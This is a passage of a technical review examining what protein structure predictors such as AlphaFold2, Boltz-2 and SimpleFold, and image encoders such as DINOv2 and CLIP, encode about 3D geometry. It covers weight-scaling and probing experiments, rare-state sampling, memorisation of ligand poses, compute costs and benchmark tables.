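Given the backbone and approximate Cβ positions, AlphaFold2 also placed side chains about as accurately as FASPR, a program built for this task, with errors of 0.91 and 0.90 Å, respectively. Gut and Lemmin conclude that the results support the idea that AlphaFold2 learned an energy function, though it works best for local interactions.

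Two of their results fit the hypothesis less well. The average TM-score was 0.41 when the template had no Cβ atoms, compared with 0.98 when a simple rule had placed those atoms from the backbone. The backbone already determines roughly where each Cβ belongs, so an energy function of the structure should hardly need them. AlphaFold2 needs them because it reads a template largely through a table of Cβ distances. They also supplied a known structure through recycling, as if the network had predicted it in an earlier pass, and this had a negligible effect. If the network simply lowered the energy of whatever structure it received, it should matter less how the structure was supplied.

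The path AlphaFold2 takes to its final structure may resemble real folding. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Chang and Perez (2026) ran AlphaFold2 without alignments or templates and obtained a series of partly folded structures. The order of these structures agreed with simulations and with experiments that infer which contacts form at the top of the folding barrier.

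The review *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* describes a broader test with less favourable results, in which Outeiral and colleagues (2022) examined eight predictors, including AlphaFold2, on 170 proteins. Of these, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through intermediates. The predictors' paths contained some information about which group a protein belonged to, but chain length alone predicted this better. Agreement on the order of contacts may also have a simple cause, because contacts between residues close along the chain tend to form early both in real folding and in a network that refines local structure first.

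AlphaFold2 predicts an exposed hydrophobic cleft in shortened myoglobin. This is another difficulty for the hypothesis, because a good energy function should penalise such a cleft. The hypothesis could still hold if the alignment had already placed the search in the complete protein's energy basin and local steps cannot leave it, but it would then no longer predict that the network can fold unfamiliar chains.

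### Scaling down the Evoformer's weights

Mehta changes the network instead of its input. The method replaces each weight table W in the first d of the Evoformer's 48 blocks with

W′ = λ G_σ(W)

where G_σ averages each weight with its neighbours in the table and λ shrinks the result. The main experiments use λ = 0.75 and σ = 0.30, at which the averaging is very slight. Along one axis of the table, a weight keeps 99.2% of its own value and takes 0.4% from each neighbour. A weight of 0.40 between neighbours of 0.10 and −0.20 becomes 0.2973, compared with 0.3000 from scaling alone.

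The total change splits into two parts:

W′ − W = (λ − 1)W + λ(G_σ(W) − W)

The first part, pure scaling, makes up more than 99% of the squared size of the change, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when each block contributes less. Smoothing does matter near the point where the prediction fails: it raises the peak error at λ = 0.77 from 4.6 to 6.1 Å. Mehta has no satisfactory explanation for this. Neighbouring weights have no special relationship, because the order of a network's channels is arbitrary. Reordering the channels before smoothing would show whether any other small disturbance has the same effect.

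The work is a single-author preprint that used shallow alignments. AlphaFold2 normally receives up to 512 representative sequences and 5,120 additional ones, but Mehta supplied 64 of each, because changes to the weights have less effect when the alignment is deeper. How the network would respond with a normal alignment is unknown.

The main test protein is ubiquitin, which has 76 residues. Scaling down the first 20 blocks left the prediction within 0.9 Å of the crystal structure. The error grew to 3.9 Å with 30 blocks and 23 Å with 34, but fell to between 3 and 5 Å with 44 or more. Scaling down exactly three blocks made the structure collapse, while scaling down two or four did not. Mehta suggests that part of the damage comes from a mismatch between scaled-down and normal blocks. If so, the number of scaled-down blocks is a poor measure of how robustly the network encodes a structure.

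Mehta then followed three groups of ubiquitin's contacts across 192 combinations of λ and σ. In 84 of these, the groups broke down one after another instead of all surviving or collapsing together. The contacts around a short helix and a nearby loop broke down first. Those between the first hairpin and the main helix lasted longest in 67 combinations and tied for longest in the rest. This matches the order of stability in chemical denaturation experiments.

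The 84 combinations are neighbouring settings applied to one protein, so they are not independent tests. The longest-lasting group also consists of parts close together along the chain, which may be easier for a weakened network to predict. Chain separation can't be the whole explanation, because the contacts with ubiquitin's last strand span greater distances along the chain but did not break first.

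To test whether any change of the same size would work, Mehta added random noise to the weights, matching the squared size of the original change in every table. 80% of these runs produced broken chains, typically with 25 broken bonds. Only 18% of the runs with scaling and smoothing produced broken chains, and nearly all of those had a single stretched bond. A second control kept the frequency pattern of the change but scrambled its alignment with the weights. It produced intact chains for some random draws and badly broken ones for others.

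These controls show that the size of the change isn't what matters, but changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage. Multiplying a linear layer's weights by 0.75 shrinks its output without changing its direction, whereas random noise changes the direction too. A fairer comparison would weaken the network gently in another way, such as skipping blocks, and check whether the contacts break in the same order. Mehta accepts that the orderly response could just be the network failing smoothly.

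Mehta also examined the network's pair representation. One analysis used only the lengths of the pair vectors. Mehta subtracted the average over all conditions at each stage, and a single direction then accounted for 97% of the differences between conditions. This is unsurprising when one setting, λ, dominates the experiment. Because this analysis ignores the directions of the vectors, it can't show which distances changed. Another analysis compared individual residue pairs. Smoothing mainly affected about 200 to 300 of ubiquitin's 2,850 pairs, and the most sensitive ones lay at the boundaries between stable and fragile groups of contacts. Fitting a distance probe to the unmodified network and then applying it to the weakened one would show how the encoded distances changed.

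KaiB, a protein from the circadian clock of cyanobacteria, is a harder test because it switches between two folds, and AlphaFold2 predicts only one of them. Weakening the network did not move the prediction to the other fold. It might have done so if the network had learned a complete energy function, which should have a second minimum there. Across all five versions of AlphaFold2, the structures gradually lost similarity to both folds. Only 31 of 71,775 had a TM-score above 0.5 to the other fold, and none of these resembled it.

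This is evidence that the network has not learned a complete energy function, but it doesn't prove that the network has no information about the second fold. The pair vectors could contain weak evidence of that fold that doesn't affect the predicted coordinates, and distograms might show a second peak. Researchers have also obtained more varied predictions by changing which related sequences AlphaFold2 receives, an input that scaling the weights leaves unchanged.

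The five versions predict different structures for α-synuclein, a protein with no fixed shape. With unchanged weights, one predicts an extended chain that is 45% helix, and another predicts a compact chain with no helix. With scaling, the radius of gyration varied by 14.6% between versions, compared with 2.3% for ubiquitin. Each version's structures therefore partly reflect its own training run, and agreement between runs is a useful minimum requirement for concluding that something was learned from the data.

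### Rare structures in Boltz-2

Boltz-2 can generate alternative structures without changes to the network, because its diffusion module starts from random positions and adds more random noise as it refines them. Repeated runs therefore give different structures, but one with a probability of 0.003% would appear on average only once in about 33,000 runs.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, a single-author preprint by Muhammad Hasyim, finds such structures more efficiently through transition path sampling, a method from molecular simulation. The sampler takes a completed run, keeps its steps up to a chosen point, and replaces each later random number ξ with

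ξ′ = ρξ + √(1 − ρ²) z

where z is a new random number and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Since ρ² and 1 − ρ² add up to 1, the new numbers have the same distribution as the old ones. The sampler then accepts the new structure with probability

min(1, exp(V(s) − V(s′)))

where s and s′ describe the old and new structures, for example by the distance between two parts of the protein. V is a penalty that grows for structures the sampler has already visited often. Reweighting the results by exp(V) removes the effect of the penalty and gives estimates of how often the unmodified Boltz-2 would produce each structure.

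Unlike strong steering or weight scaling, this produces only structures that Boltz-2 could generate in an ordinary run. The trunk's output stays fixed, so if one protein gives both open and closed structures, its single and pair representations must allow both, although the diffusion module determines how often each appears.

Boltz-2 strongly favours one structure in several proteins that should be more flexible.

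| Alternative state | Probability in Boltz-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chignolin, a ten-residue hairpin, unfolded | 0.0025% | about 45% in experiments |
| Src kinase with its regulatory clamp released | 0.081% | 25% for a related kinase, Hck |
| EF-Tu, a bacterial protein, open while bound to GDP | 0.0009% | the crystal structure is open |

The rare structures can still be physically sensible. Without a bound molecule, EF-Tu opens in Boltz-2 through a half-open form that has no counterpart in the training data. This form is an energy minimum in one force field, a conventional physical model of the energy, but not in a second. For Src kinase, the sampler never reached the active form, but the residues that fluctuated most in Boltz-2 were largely those that differ most between the inactive and active crystal structures (rank correlation 0.84). The network seems to have learned which parts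 can move, even where it assigns the movement far too low a probability.

Other alternatives have no such support. Boltz-2 assigns a probability of 7.9% to a second position of a drug in the kinase MEK1, but the force field has no minimum there. In that position, the drug's amine sits where many training structures of MEK1 have part of a bound nucleotide, so the position may be a mixture of memorized examples.

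Boltz-2 also got handedness wrong in these samples. The antibiotic aurodox has eleven carbon centres with a definite handedness, and Boltz-2 mirrored each of eight in about half of its structures. A typical sample had five mirrored centres. At most of these centres, the diffusion module behaves as if it had no information about handedness. The outputs cannot show whether the trunk lacks the information or the module does not use it. Hasyim did not use Boltz-2's optional corrections for this problem.

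### Physics or remembered examples

To measure the influence of the training data, Hasyim scored each sampled ligand (a small molecule bound to the protein) by its resemblance to ligands in training structures:

S = max over k of c_k [ ½F_k + ½(1 − P_k) ]

For training ligand k, F_k measures how well the chemical features overlap, P_k is the fraction of the sampled ligand's volume that lies outside ligand k, and c_k is the share of the surrounding residues that match. If F_k is 0.8, P_k is 0.3 and all the residues match, the score is 0.75.

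Boltz-2 gave different results on three complexes published after its training cutoff. In the first, the predicted position was correct and closely resembled a training example, with a similarity score of 0.85, so either physics or memory could explain it. In the second, Boltz-2 found the correct position with a probability of 74%, although that position resembled nothing in the training data. In the third, all the sampled positions were 20 to 28 Å from the correct one, and their similarity scores were several times higher than that of the correct position. Boltz-2 can therefore place a ligand without a close example to copy, but familiar examples can also lead it to the wrong place. Three chosen complexes are too few to show how often either happens.

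Mutating the binding site is a more direct way to separate the two explanations. Suppose positively charged residues hold a negatively charged ligand in its pocket. If the predictor uses these charges, replacing the residues with negative ones should shift the ligand or drive it out. If the predictor has memorized where this kind of ligand binds in this kind of protein, the ligand's predicted position should barely change. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill applied tests of this sort in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein–ligand interactions* (2025). Hasyim cites their work among the evidence that co-folding models can keep placing a ligand in a memorized position after mutations have disrupted the pocket.

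Such a result is strong evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on the contacts that should hold the ligand in place. But a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, because it returns coordinates for every molecule it receives, even if two of them don't bind. Its confidence is as important as the ligand's position for this reason. The alignment may also affect the prediction. If most of the aligned relatives still have the original pocket, the network receives evidence for that pocket along with the mutated sequence, and using this evidence is different from recalling a training structure.

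A network that fails on mutated pockets may still use chemistry elsewhere. Lu and colleagues' charge steering changed the distances between parts of a protein chain in all three networks they tested, including Boltz-1. A network could use charge to arrange a chain but rely on familiar examples to place a ligand. Activation patching could help test this by copying the pair vectors between ligand and pocket from the run on the original protein into the run on the mutated one, and the reverse. If the mutation barely changes those vectors, the trunk is insensitive to it. If the vectors change but the ligand stays where it was, the diffusion module is the more likely source of the memorized position.

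## SimpleFold and other predictors without a pair representation

AlphaFold2, ESMFold and Boltz all keep a vector for every pair of residues, so experiments on them can't show whether accurate prediction requires these pair vectors. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that has only one vector per residue and uses no alignment or triangle layers. Its accuracy on single protein chains comes close to ESMFold's. But it was trained mostly on structures predicted by pair-based networks, and tests on molecular complexes suggest that keeping pair vectors helps.

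### Coordinates from noise

SimpleFold starts from random atom positions and moves them step by step into a structure, a method called flow matching. Each training example mixes the true positions x with random positions ε:

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network receives x_t, t and the sequence, and learns to predict the velocity x − ε. If an atom's true coordinate is 8 and its random one is −2, then at t = 0.25 it sits at 0.5. The velocity is 10, and following it for the remaining 0.75 units of time leads to 8. To predict a new structure, the network starts from pure noise and takes up to 500 small steps, each based on the positions it has reached so far.

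Every part of the network consists of ordinary transformer blocks. An encoder turns each atom's current position and type into a vector and averages the vectors within each residue. The trunk combines these averages with ESM-2's activations for the same residues and updates the combined vectors in up to 36 blocks. A decoder then copies each residue's vector back to its atoms and predicts their velocities.

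If the positions in x_t rotate, the correct velocities rotate with them. AlphaFold2's structure module has this symmetry built in, but an ordinary transformer does not. Wang and colleagues therefore rotate every training structure at random, so that the network trains on proteins in all orientations. Rotations preserve handedness, and the velocity loss compares coordinates, so the network can still learn handedness.

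Wang and colleagues don't report how consistent SimpleFold's predictions are under rotation. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this for a transformer that predicts the forces on atoms from their coordinates. They predicted the forces for a molecule before and after rotating it, then applied the same rotation to the first set of forces and compared the two sets. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. For a single force, 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Training can therefore produce a model whose predictions rotate almost exactly with its input.

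SimpleFold has no pair vectors, but its training uses pairwise distances. A second loss compares predicted and true distances between atoms less than 15 Å apart. When Wang and colleagues left this loss out of the final training stage, the score for local accuracy over all atoms fell from about 0.76 to 0.71, but the TM-score for the overall fold did not fall. The earlier stage had used the loss, so this test doesn't show whether SimpleFold could learn to fold proteins without it.

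### Accuracy on the same proteins

Wang and colleagues compared predictors on 183 proteins from CAMEO22, a standard benchmark, and 70 from CASP14. The table gives average TM-scores, and the parameter counts exclude ESM-2.

| Model | Parameters | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 95 million | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 710 million | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, largest | 2.86 billion | 0.837 | 0.720 |
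| SimpleFold, medium | 687 million | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| SimpleFold, smallest | 94 million | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the better comparison because, like SimpleFold, it relies on ESM-2 and uses no alignment. The largest SimpleFold is slightly worse than ESMFold on CAMEO22 and slightly better on CASP14, where the median scores are equal at 0.792. The medium version, which is about the size of ESMFold, scores lower on both. So a network can reach this accuracy without a pair representation, but having one may let a smaller network do so. SimpleFold's gap to AlphaFold2 on CASP14 is weak evidence that pair vectors help, since ESMFold has them and is just as far behind.

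When SimpleFold fails, it mostly gets the helices and strands right but arranges them wrongly. ESMFold makes the same kind of error on some of the same proteins. Wang and colleagues attribute this overlap to the ESM-2 activations that both models use. If those activations contain no usable evidence about which parts far apart in the sequence touch, neither model's trunk can supply it.

SimpleFold's training data complicates its comparison with predictors that use a pair representation. The model was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures, 270,000 AlphaFold2 predictions for well-studied proteins, and a collection of AlphaFold2 and ESMFold predictions (1.9 million for most versions and 8.6 million for the largest). AlphaFold2 and ESMFold both use pair representations, which may therefore have contributed to SimpleFold's accuracy through its training examples.

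To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the medium version without any structures from other predictors. With experimental structures alone, it scored 0.785 on CAMEO22 and 0.606 on CASP14. They then used it to predict structures for the same sequences, trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions, and repeated the process once. The scores rose to 0.805 and 0.649, compared with 0.829 and 0.680 for the version trained on AlphaFold2's and ESMFold's predictions. Most of the accuracy thus doesn't depend on training with predictions from pair-based models, although they help.

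### Pairwise relations inside attention

As in ESM-2, each attention head in SimpleFold's trunk calculates a score for every ordered pair of residues, and the largest version has 32 heads in each block. These scores determine how much information passes between the residues' vectors, but the scores themselves aren't passed to the next block. Any information about a pair that the next block uses has to be in the vectors of the two residues.

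Distance is easy to recompute in this way if the vectors contain coordinates. For positions x_i and x_j,

−γ|x_i − x_j|² = 2γ x_i·x_j − γ|x_j|² − γ|x_i|²

where γ sets how quickly attention falls with distance. The last term is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it. The other two terms are the dot product of (2γx_i, −γ), computed from residue i, and (x_j, |x_j|²), computed from residue j. A head with these four numbers per residue attends to its neighbours in proportion to exp(−γd²). With γ = 0.1 and distances in ångströms, a residue 2 Å away gets about 25 times as much attention as one 6 Å away.

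Distances computed from coordinates also fit together automatically, which removes one of the reasons for triangle layers.

Kreiman and colleagues trained a transformer to predict forces and found that its attention depends on the distance r between atoms. The model receives atom types and coordinates but no list of neighbouring atoms, and it learned from quantum-mechanical calculations for a wide range of molecules. In early layers, the average attention between two atoms falls roughly as 1/r². In later layers it falls more slowly, roughly as 1/r, and levels off beyond about 20 Å. Kreiman and colleagues suggest that the network first models local surroundings and then longer-range effects.

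Individual heads vary a lot around these averages. Some attend to a fixed number of nearest atoms regardless of distance, and some attend more to distant atoms than to close ones. Kreiman and colleagues measured the radius that contains 90% of each atom's attention. In early layers, this radius hardly depends on the atom's surroundings, but in later layers it grows when the atom is isolated.

Distant atoms can still matter in total when attention per pair declines with distance. Under a 1/r² rule, each atom at 8 Å gets a quarter of the attention of one at 4 Å. But in a densely filled region the number of atoms at distance r grows as r², so there are about four times as many atoms at 8 Å, and the total attention at the two distances is about the same.

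For a more controlled test, Kreiman and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial energies, the sum of 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, with α set to 1, 2 or 4. Attention fell more steeply with distance when α was larger, and the fitted exponents moved closer to the true ones with more data and larger networks. This links the attention pattern to the task, which its resemblance to electrostatics alone could not do. But they didn't patch or remove the attention, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the predictions rely on it.

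The force-predicting transformer receives the true geometry as input, whereas SimpleFold has to produce it. The force-predicting transformer's attention therefore shows only what SimpleFold's blocks could compute. Wang and colleagues measured SimpleFold's accuracy but did not probe its residue vectors or examine its attention, so its internal geometry remains unexamined. *Two Stages of Folding* notes that earlier interpretability work on protein folding focused on sequence encoders, and all three trunks it studies have pair vectors.

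Probing SimpleFold would require care because its input coordinates, x_t, get closer to the final structure as t approaches 1. A distance probe at t = 0.9 could succeed just by reading those coordinates. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of distances computed directly from x_t, at several values of t, would show what the trunk adds.

### Keeping pairs but simplifying the trunk

Other networks keep pair vectors but update them less or not at all. In *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026), the module that produces coordinates builds a pair representation from chain separation and the current distances between residues. This representation influences attention in all five layers, but no layer updates it. *Proteina* (2025) describes a generator of new protein structures that also uses pair vectors to guide attention and optionally updates them. Its largest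 models have about 400 million parameters in the transformer and only 17 million in triangle layers.

The most systematic comparison is in *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, which replaces the trunk of Boltz-1 and trains each version the same way. Pairmixer keeps triangle multiplication but drops triangle attention and all updates to the single representation. A third version, called the Transformer, updates only the single representation. The results below cover up to 539 test structures and count the best of five predictions. The last column gives the share of protein–protein interfaces predicted acceptably.

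| Trunk | Training cost (GPU-days) | lDDT | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairformer (Boltz-1) | 421 | 0.78 | 64% |
| Pairmixer | 269 | 0.78 | 63% |
| Transformer | 232 | 0.70 | 53% |

On 70 antibody–antigen complexes, Pairformer and Pairmixer each succeed on 23%, while the Transformer succeeds on 8%. Enlarging the Transformer barely helps, since its lDDT is 0.68 at the smallest size and 0.69 at the largest before the final training stage.

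The Transformer still uses pair vectors, however. A separate module computes them from the alignment, and they guide the Transformer's attention and then go to the diffusion module. Before they reach the diffusion module, the network adds one term from each residue's vector to the pair vector. As with PairSAE's decoder, such a sum can't mark two particular residues as belonging together. The diffusion module also receives the residue vectors, so it could compute some relations from those, but the design may put the Transformer at a disadvantage. The result also doesn't contradict SimpleFold's, because SimpleFold predicts single chains, uses ESM-2 and was trained on different data.

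Removing one component at a time from a small, 12-layer Pairformer shows which matter most after a short training run.

| Removed | lDDT | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 57% |
| Updates to the single representation | 0.73 | 57% |
| Triangle attention | 0.70 | 55% |
| Triangle multiplication | 0.70 | 53% |

Longer training makes up for the loss of triangle attention in Pairmixer. Removing updates to the single representation has only a small effect, which is consistent with the finding that Boltz-1's trunk builds its geometry mainly in pair vectors.

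Few of those pairs seem to matter in any one triangle multiplication. Ignoring the 75% of pairs with the shortest vectors hardly changed Pairmixer's accuracy. Ignoring pairs at random lowered accuracy once more than about 25% were ignored. At that rate, only 56% of the triangle terms remain, because each term needs two pairs. Limiting the layer to pairs at most 256 positions apart also lowered accuracy substantially, so some of the important pairs link positions that are far apart along the chain. These tests show which pairs the network needs, but not what geometry their vectors encode.

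### Structure tokens

ESM3, a protein language model that handles structure as well as sequence, replaces coordinates with structure tokens. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and describes the local neighbourhood of one residue. A chain of 300 residues becomes 300 tokens, which a transformer can predict much as it would predict words. A decoder then turns the tokens back into coordinates.

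Wang and colleagues found that ESM3 had an average TM-score of 0.746 on CAMEO22 and 0.534 on CASP14, well below those of SimpleFold and ESMFold. They sampled ESM3's tokens at a temperature of 1.4, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, so it might do better with other settings. The scores also don't separate errors in choosing tokens from errors in decoding them.

*FoldToken2* (2024) describes a 12-layer transformer that predicts structure tokens from sequence. It was trained on 16,000 structures and did not work as well as expected. SimpleFold's training data included ten times as many experimental structures, but the two systems also differ in many other ways.

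*Trion-1* (2026) maps attention in two models of this kind, DPLM2 and its own Trion-1, for one protein. Structure tokens attend strongly to the amino acids at the same positions in the sequence. In DPLM2, this could result from position labels that align structure tokens with amino acids, but similar patterns appear in Trion-1, which lacks such labels. The maps come from the layer where the pattern is strongest, so they don't show how common it is. The paper proposes that these models infer contacts from sequence and then structure from contacts, but attention to matching positions is not evidence that they infer contacts. Whether the models represent distances between remote residues remains untested.

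### How cost grows with length

Doubling the number of residues L quadruples the storage for pair vectors, from 32 million numbers at 500 residues to 128 million at 1,000. A triangle layer compares every pair with each possible third residue, so its work grows with L³. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) notes that triangle attention requires eight times as much computation when the length of the training examples doubles.

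The whole trunk grows more slowly at ordinary lengths, because much of its work is done separately on each pair. According to the Pairmixer paper's formulas, a Pairformer block needs approximately

12L³C + 68L²C²

arithmetic operations, where C is the number of channels per pair. With C = 128, the cubic term is the larger one only above about 725 residues, and going from 512 to 1,024 multiplies the total by 5.7. Measured times show a similar trend. Boltz-1 takes 34 seconds at a length of 512 and about 1,000 seconds at 2,048, while Pairmixer takes 21 and 250.

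SimpleFold avoids the cubic term, but it has to run its network hundreds of times. For a protein of 256 residues, one pass through the largest version takes about 1.4 trillion operations, compared with 3.4 trillion for ESMFold and 31 trillion for AlphaFold2. Its 500 passes add up to about 690 trillion operations. Reducing the number of passes to 200 hardly affected the accuracy of the medium version, but with 50 passes its TM-score on CAMEO22 fell from 0.829 to 0.654.

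Wang and colleagues timed the models on the same type of processor.

| Model | 256 residues | 512 residues | 1,024 residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 8.0 s | 25.5 s | 111.5 s |
| ESMFold | 1.7 s | 7.4 s | 43.6 s |
| SimpleFold, largest, 200 steps | 15.6 s | 27.8 s | 44.6 s |

When protein length doubles from 512 to 1,024 residues, ESMFold's running time grows almost sixfold, while SimpleFold's grows by a factor of 1.6. The largest SimpleFold therefore matches ESMFold's speed only at about 1,000 residues. But with the full 500 steps, it takes 111.4 seconds at that length, the same as AlphaFold2.

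## Image encoders: depth and surface orientation

A photograph does not fully determine the shape of a scene, so an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, can only estimate depth from what it learned from other pictures. Most encoders receive no depth measurements in training, but probes can still recover the distance and orientation of surfaces from many of them, often accurately. However, the same encoders often fail to match a point between two photographs taken from very different directions.

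### What one photograph leaves open

A single photograph does not determine the shape of a scene, even if the scene's overall size is known. Each pixel fixes the direction of the point it shows but not its distance, so the depths could be wrong by a different factor at every pixel. For example, a flat print of a house, held up to the camera, can produce the same picture as the house.

A network can still estimate the shape of a scene well, because most of the shapes that fit a picture rarely occur. Floors usually fill the bottom of an indoor photograph and recede towards the middle. Parallel edges converge with distance, near objects hide far ones, and a chair that looks small is probably far away. These cues help less with a single object, which can lie in any position.

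A surface's orientation is described by its normal, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the surface. Normals can be computed from the depths of neighbouring points, but small errors in depth can change the normal a lot. If two points are 10 cm apart sideways and their depths are 2.00 and 2.05 metres, the surface between them slants by 27 degrees. Estimating the further point's depth as 2.10 metres is an error of only about 2%, but it changes the slant to 45 degrees. Researchers therefore test depth and normals separately.

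### Patches and training methods

Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and compute a vector for each. A 224 × 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. Attention passes information between patches, as it does between residues in ESM-2, so the vector for a patch of blank wall can contain information about the rest of the room.

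The encoders differ mainly in their training. DeiT III learns to predict category labels, and CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The self-supervised encoders MAE, DINO and DINOv2 need neither labels nor captions. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches, which typically cover 75% of the image. DINO runs two copies of a network on different crops of one picture, and one copy learns to reproduce the other's output. DINOv2 also learns to predict the features of hidden patches, and it was trained on a much larger, selected set of images. Stable Diffusion learns to generate pictures from text by removing noise.

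### Depth and normals from frozen features

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared 26 trained networks without changing their weights. Their probe is a small convolutional network that takes features from several layers as input. They chose a nonlinear probe because they saw no reason why an encoder should store geometry linearly. A nonlinear probe may compute some of the geometry itself, so differences between encoders are more informative than any single score.

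For depth, the probe assigns probabilities to 256 distance ranges, and the prediction is the average of their centres weighted by probability. The score is the share of pixels for which

max(d̂/d, d/d̂) < 1.25

where d is the true depth and d̂ the predicted one. For a true depth of 2 metres, any prediction between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts. The score for normals is the share of pixels with an error below 11.25 degrees.

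The rooms come from NYUv2, a set of indoor pictures with depth from a Kinect sensor. The objects come from NAVI, which aligns accurate 3D models with photographs. El Banani and colleagues rescaled the depths in each object picture to run from 0 to 1, because probes trained on metres mostly predicted the object's average distance. The table gives percentages.

| Encoder | Training | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
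|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | self-supervision | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DeiT III | labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | image generation | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| MiDaS | depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| MAE | self-supervision | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| CLIP | captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

CLIP scores 52% for rooms, but its predicted depth maps are blurry and seem to reflect little more than the rule that floors are close. Its score therefore suggests roughly how well a model can do with only crude expectations about rooms. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of even this score depends on CLIP's training.

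DINOv2 does better than MiDaS, even though MiDaS is larger and was trained to predict depth. MiDaS's training ignores absolute scale, which is a disadvantage on rooms, where depth is measured in metres. But DINOv2 also leads on objects, where the rescaling removes that disadvantage. DINOv2 may also have an advantage on rooms because its developers used several existing datasets, including NYUv2, to select its training images.

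Caption training alone does not explain CLIP's low scores. A convolutional network trained the same way scored 78.1% on indoor depth, compared with 52.5% for a transformer trained on the same image collection, LAION. Stable Diffusion also learned from LAION. The architecture and the training task apparently interact, but El Banani and colleagues did not determine how.

Encoders that score well on depth usually also score well on surface normals, with correlations above 0.82 across encoders. Within DINOv2, however, the pixel-to-pixel correlation between depth errors and normal errors is only 0.13. The two kinds of error tend to occur in different places, perhaps because the tasks depend on different visual cues.

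DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, appears to encode depth even better. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a stricter test in which a single linear layer reads depth from the final patch vectors. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that DINOv3's geometric information is notably better and that, when adapted to predict relative depth, DINOv3 already outperforms Depth Anything, a series of networks built for that purpose.

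### Matching the same point in two views

El Banani and colleagues also tested whether an encoder gives the same point similar vectors in two photographs. This test needs no trained probe. For a point p in one image, they find the two points in the other image whose vectors are most similar, q₀ and q₁, and compute

r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁)

where D is the cosine distance between the vectors. If the distances are 0.10 and 0.40, r is 0.75 and the match is distinctive. If they are 0.10 and 0.11, r is only 0.09, as might happen with two legs of the same chair. They keep the 1,000 matches with the highest r and count how many are correct to within a set distance.

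The table gives the percentage of correct matches on NAVI objects by the angle between the two views. Each encoder's results are from the layer with the highest average.

| Encoder | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
| MiDaS | 82.2 | 56.3 | 33.1 | 22.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
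| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Matching gets harder for any method as the views share less of the surface, but accuracy drops much more for some encoders than for others. Stable Diffusion is slightly ahead of DINOv2 for nearby views but finds only about a third as many correct matches at the widest angles. In rooms, too, every encoder matches poorly when the viewpoint changes by more than 60 degrees.

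The results for depth and matching are compatible because depth is measured from the camera. If a table corner is 2 metres away in one photograph and 3 metres away in another, an encoder with perfect depth would represent the corner differently in each, and nothing would have to link the two representations. Good depth probe results therefore show that the encoder represents the surfaces visible in each picture, but not that it represents the object the same way from every viewpoint.

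An encoder could fail the matching test and still contain accurate geometry, because the test requires patch vectors that hardly change with viewpoint. If depth and orientation strongly influence these vectors, the vectors for the same point become less similar when the camera moves. A trained readout might still be able to combine the two views.

The errors suggest that many matches depend on recognising parts. When matching different chairs seen from different sides, Stable Diffusion's vectors tend to pair a leg with the wrong leg, or a corner of the seat with the wrong corner. The vectors seem to combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, such as "chair leg on the right", so they match parts correctly only until the camera moves to the other side of the chair.

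*SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately, using pictures from 100 categories of objects and animals. DINOv2 finds the right kind of part, such as any wheel, in 78.9% of cases, and the exact part, such as the front left wheel, in 60.4%. DINOv3 scores lower on both, at 69.7% and 55.5%, but on a version of the test that concentrates on geometry it scores 76.0%, compared with 71.9% for DINOv2. So DINOv3 seems to rely less on the kind of part and more on its position, but it still confuses repeated parts.

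### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Before this comparison, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, had trained linear probes to predict depth from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion while it generated pictures in 15 steps. A generated picture has no true depth, so they used MiDaS's depth estimates as labels. At the last step, the probes had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on a copy with random weights.

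They also probed for the main object in each picture and measured the overlap between the predicted region A and the labelled region B with the Dice coefficient:

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The overlap score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The average score was 0.85 for the trained network and at most 0.30 for the random one.

Most of the improvement came within the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise. For one image of a hotel room, the probe showed the layout at step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the unfinished picture until step 11. The rough layout of a scene is thus fixed in the generator long before the details appear.

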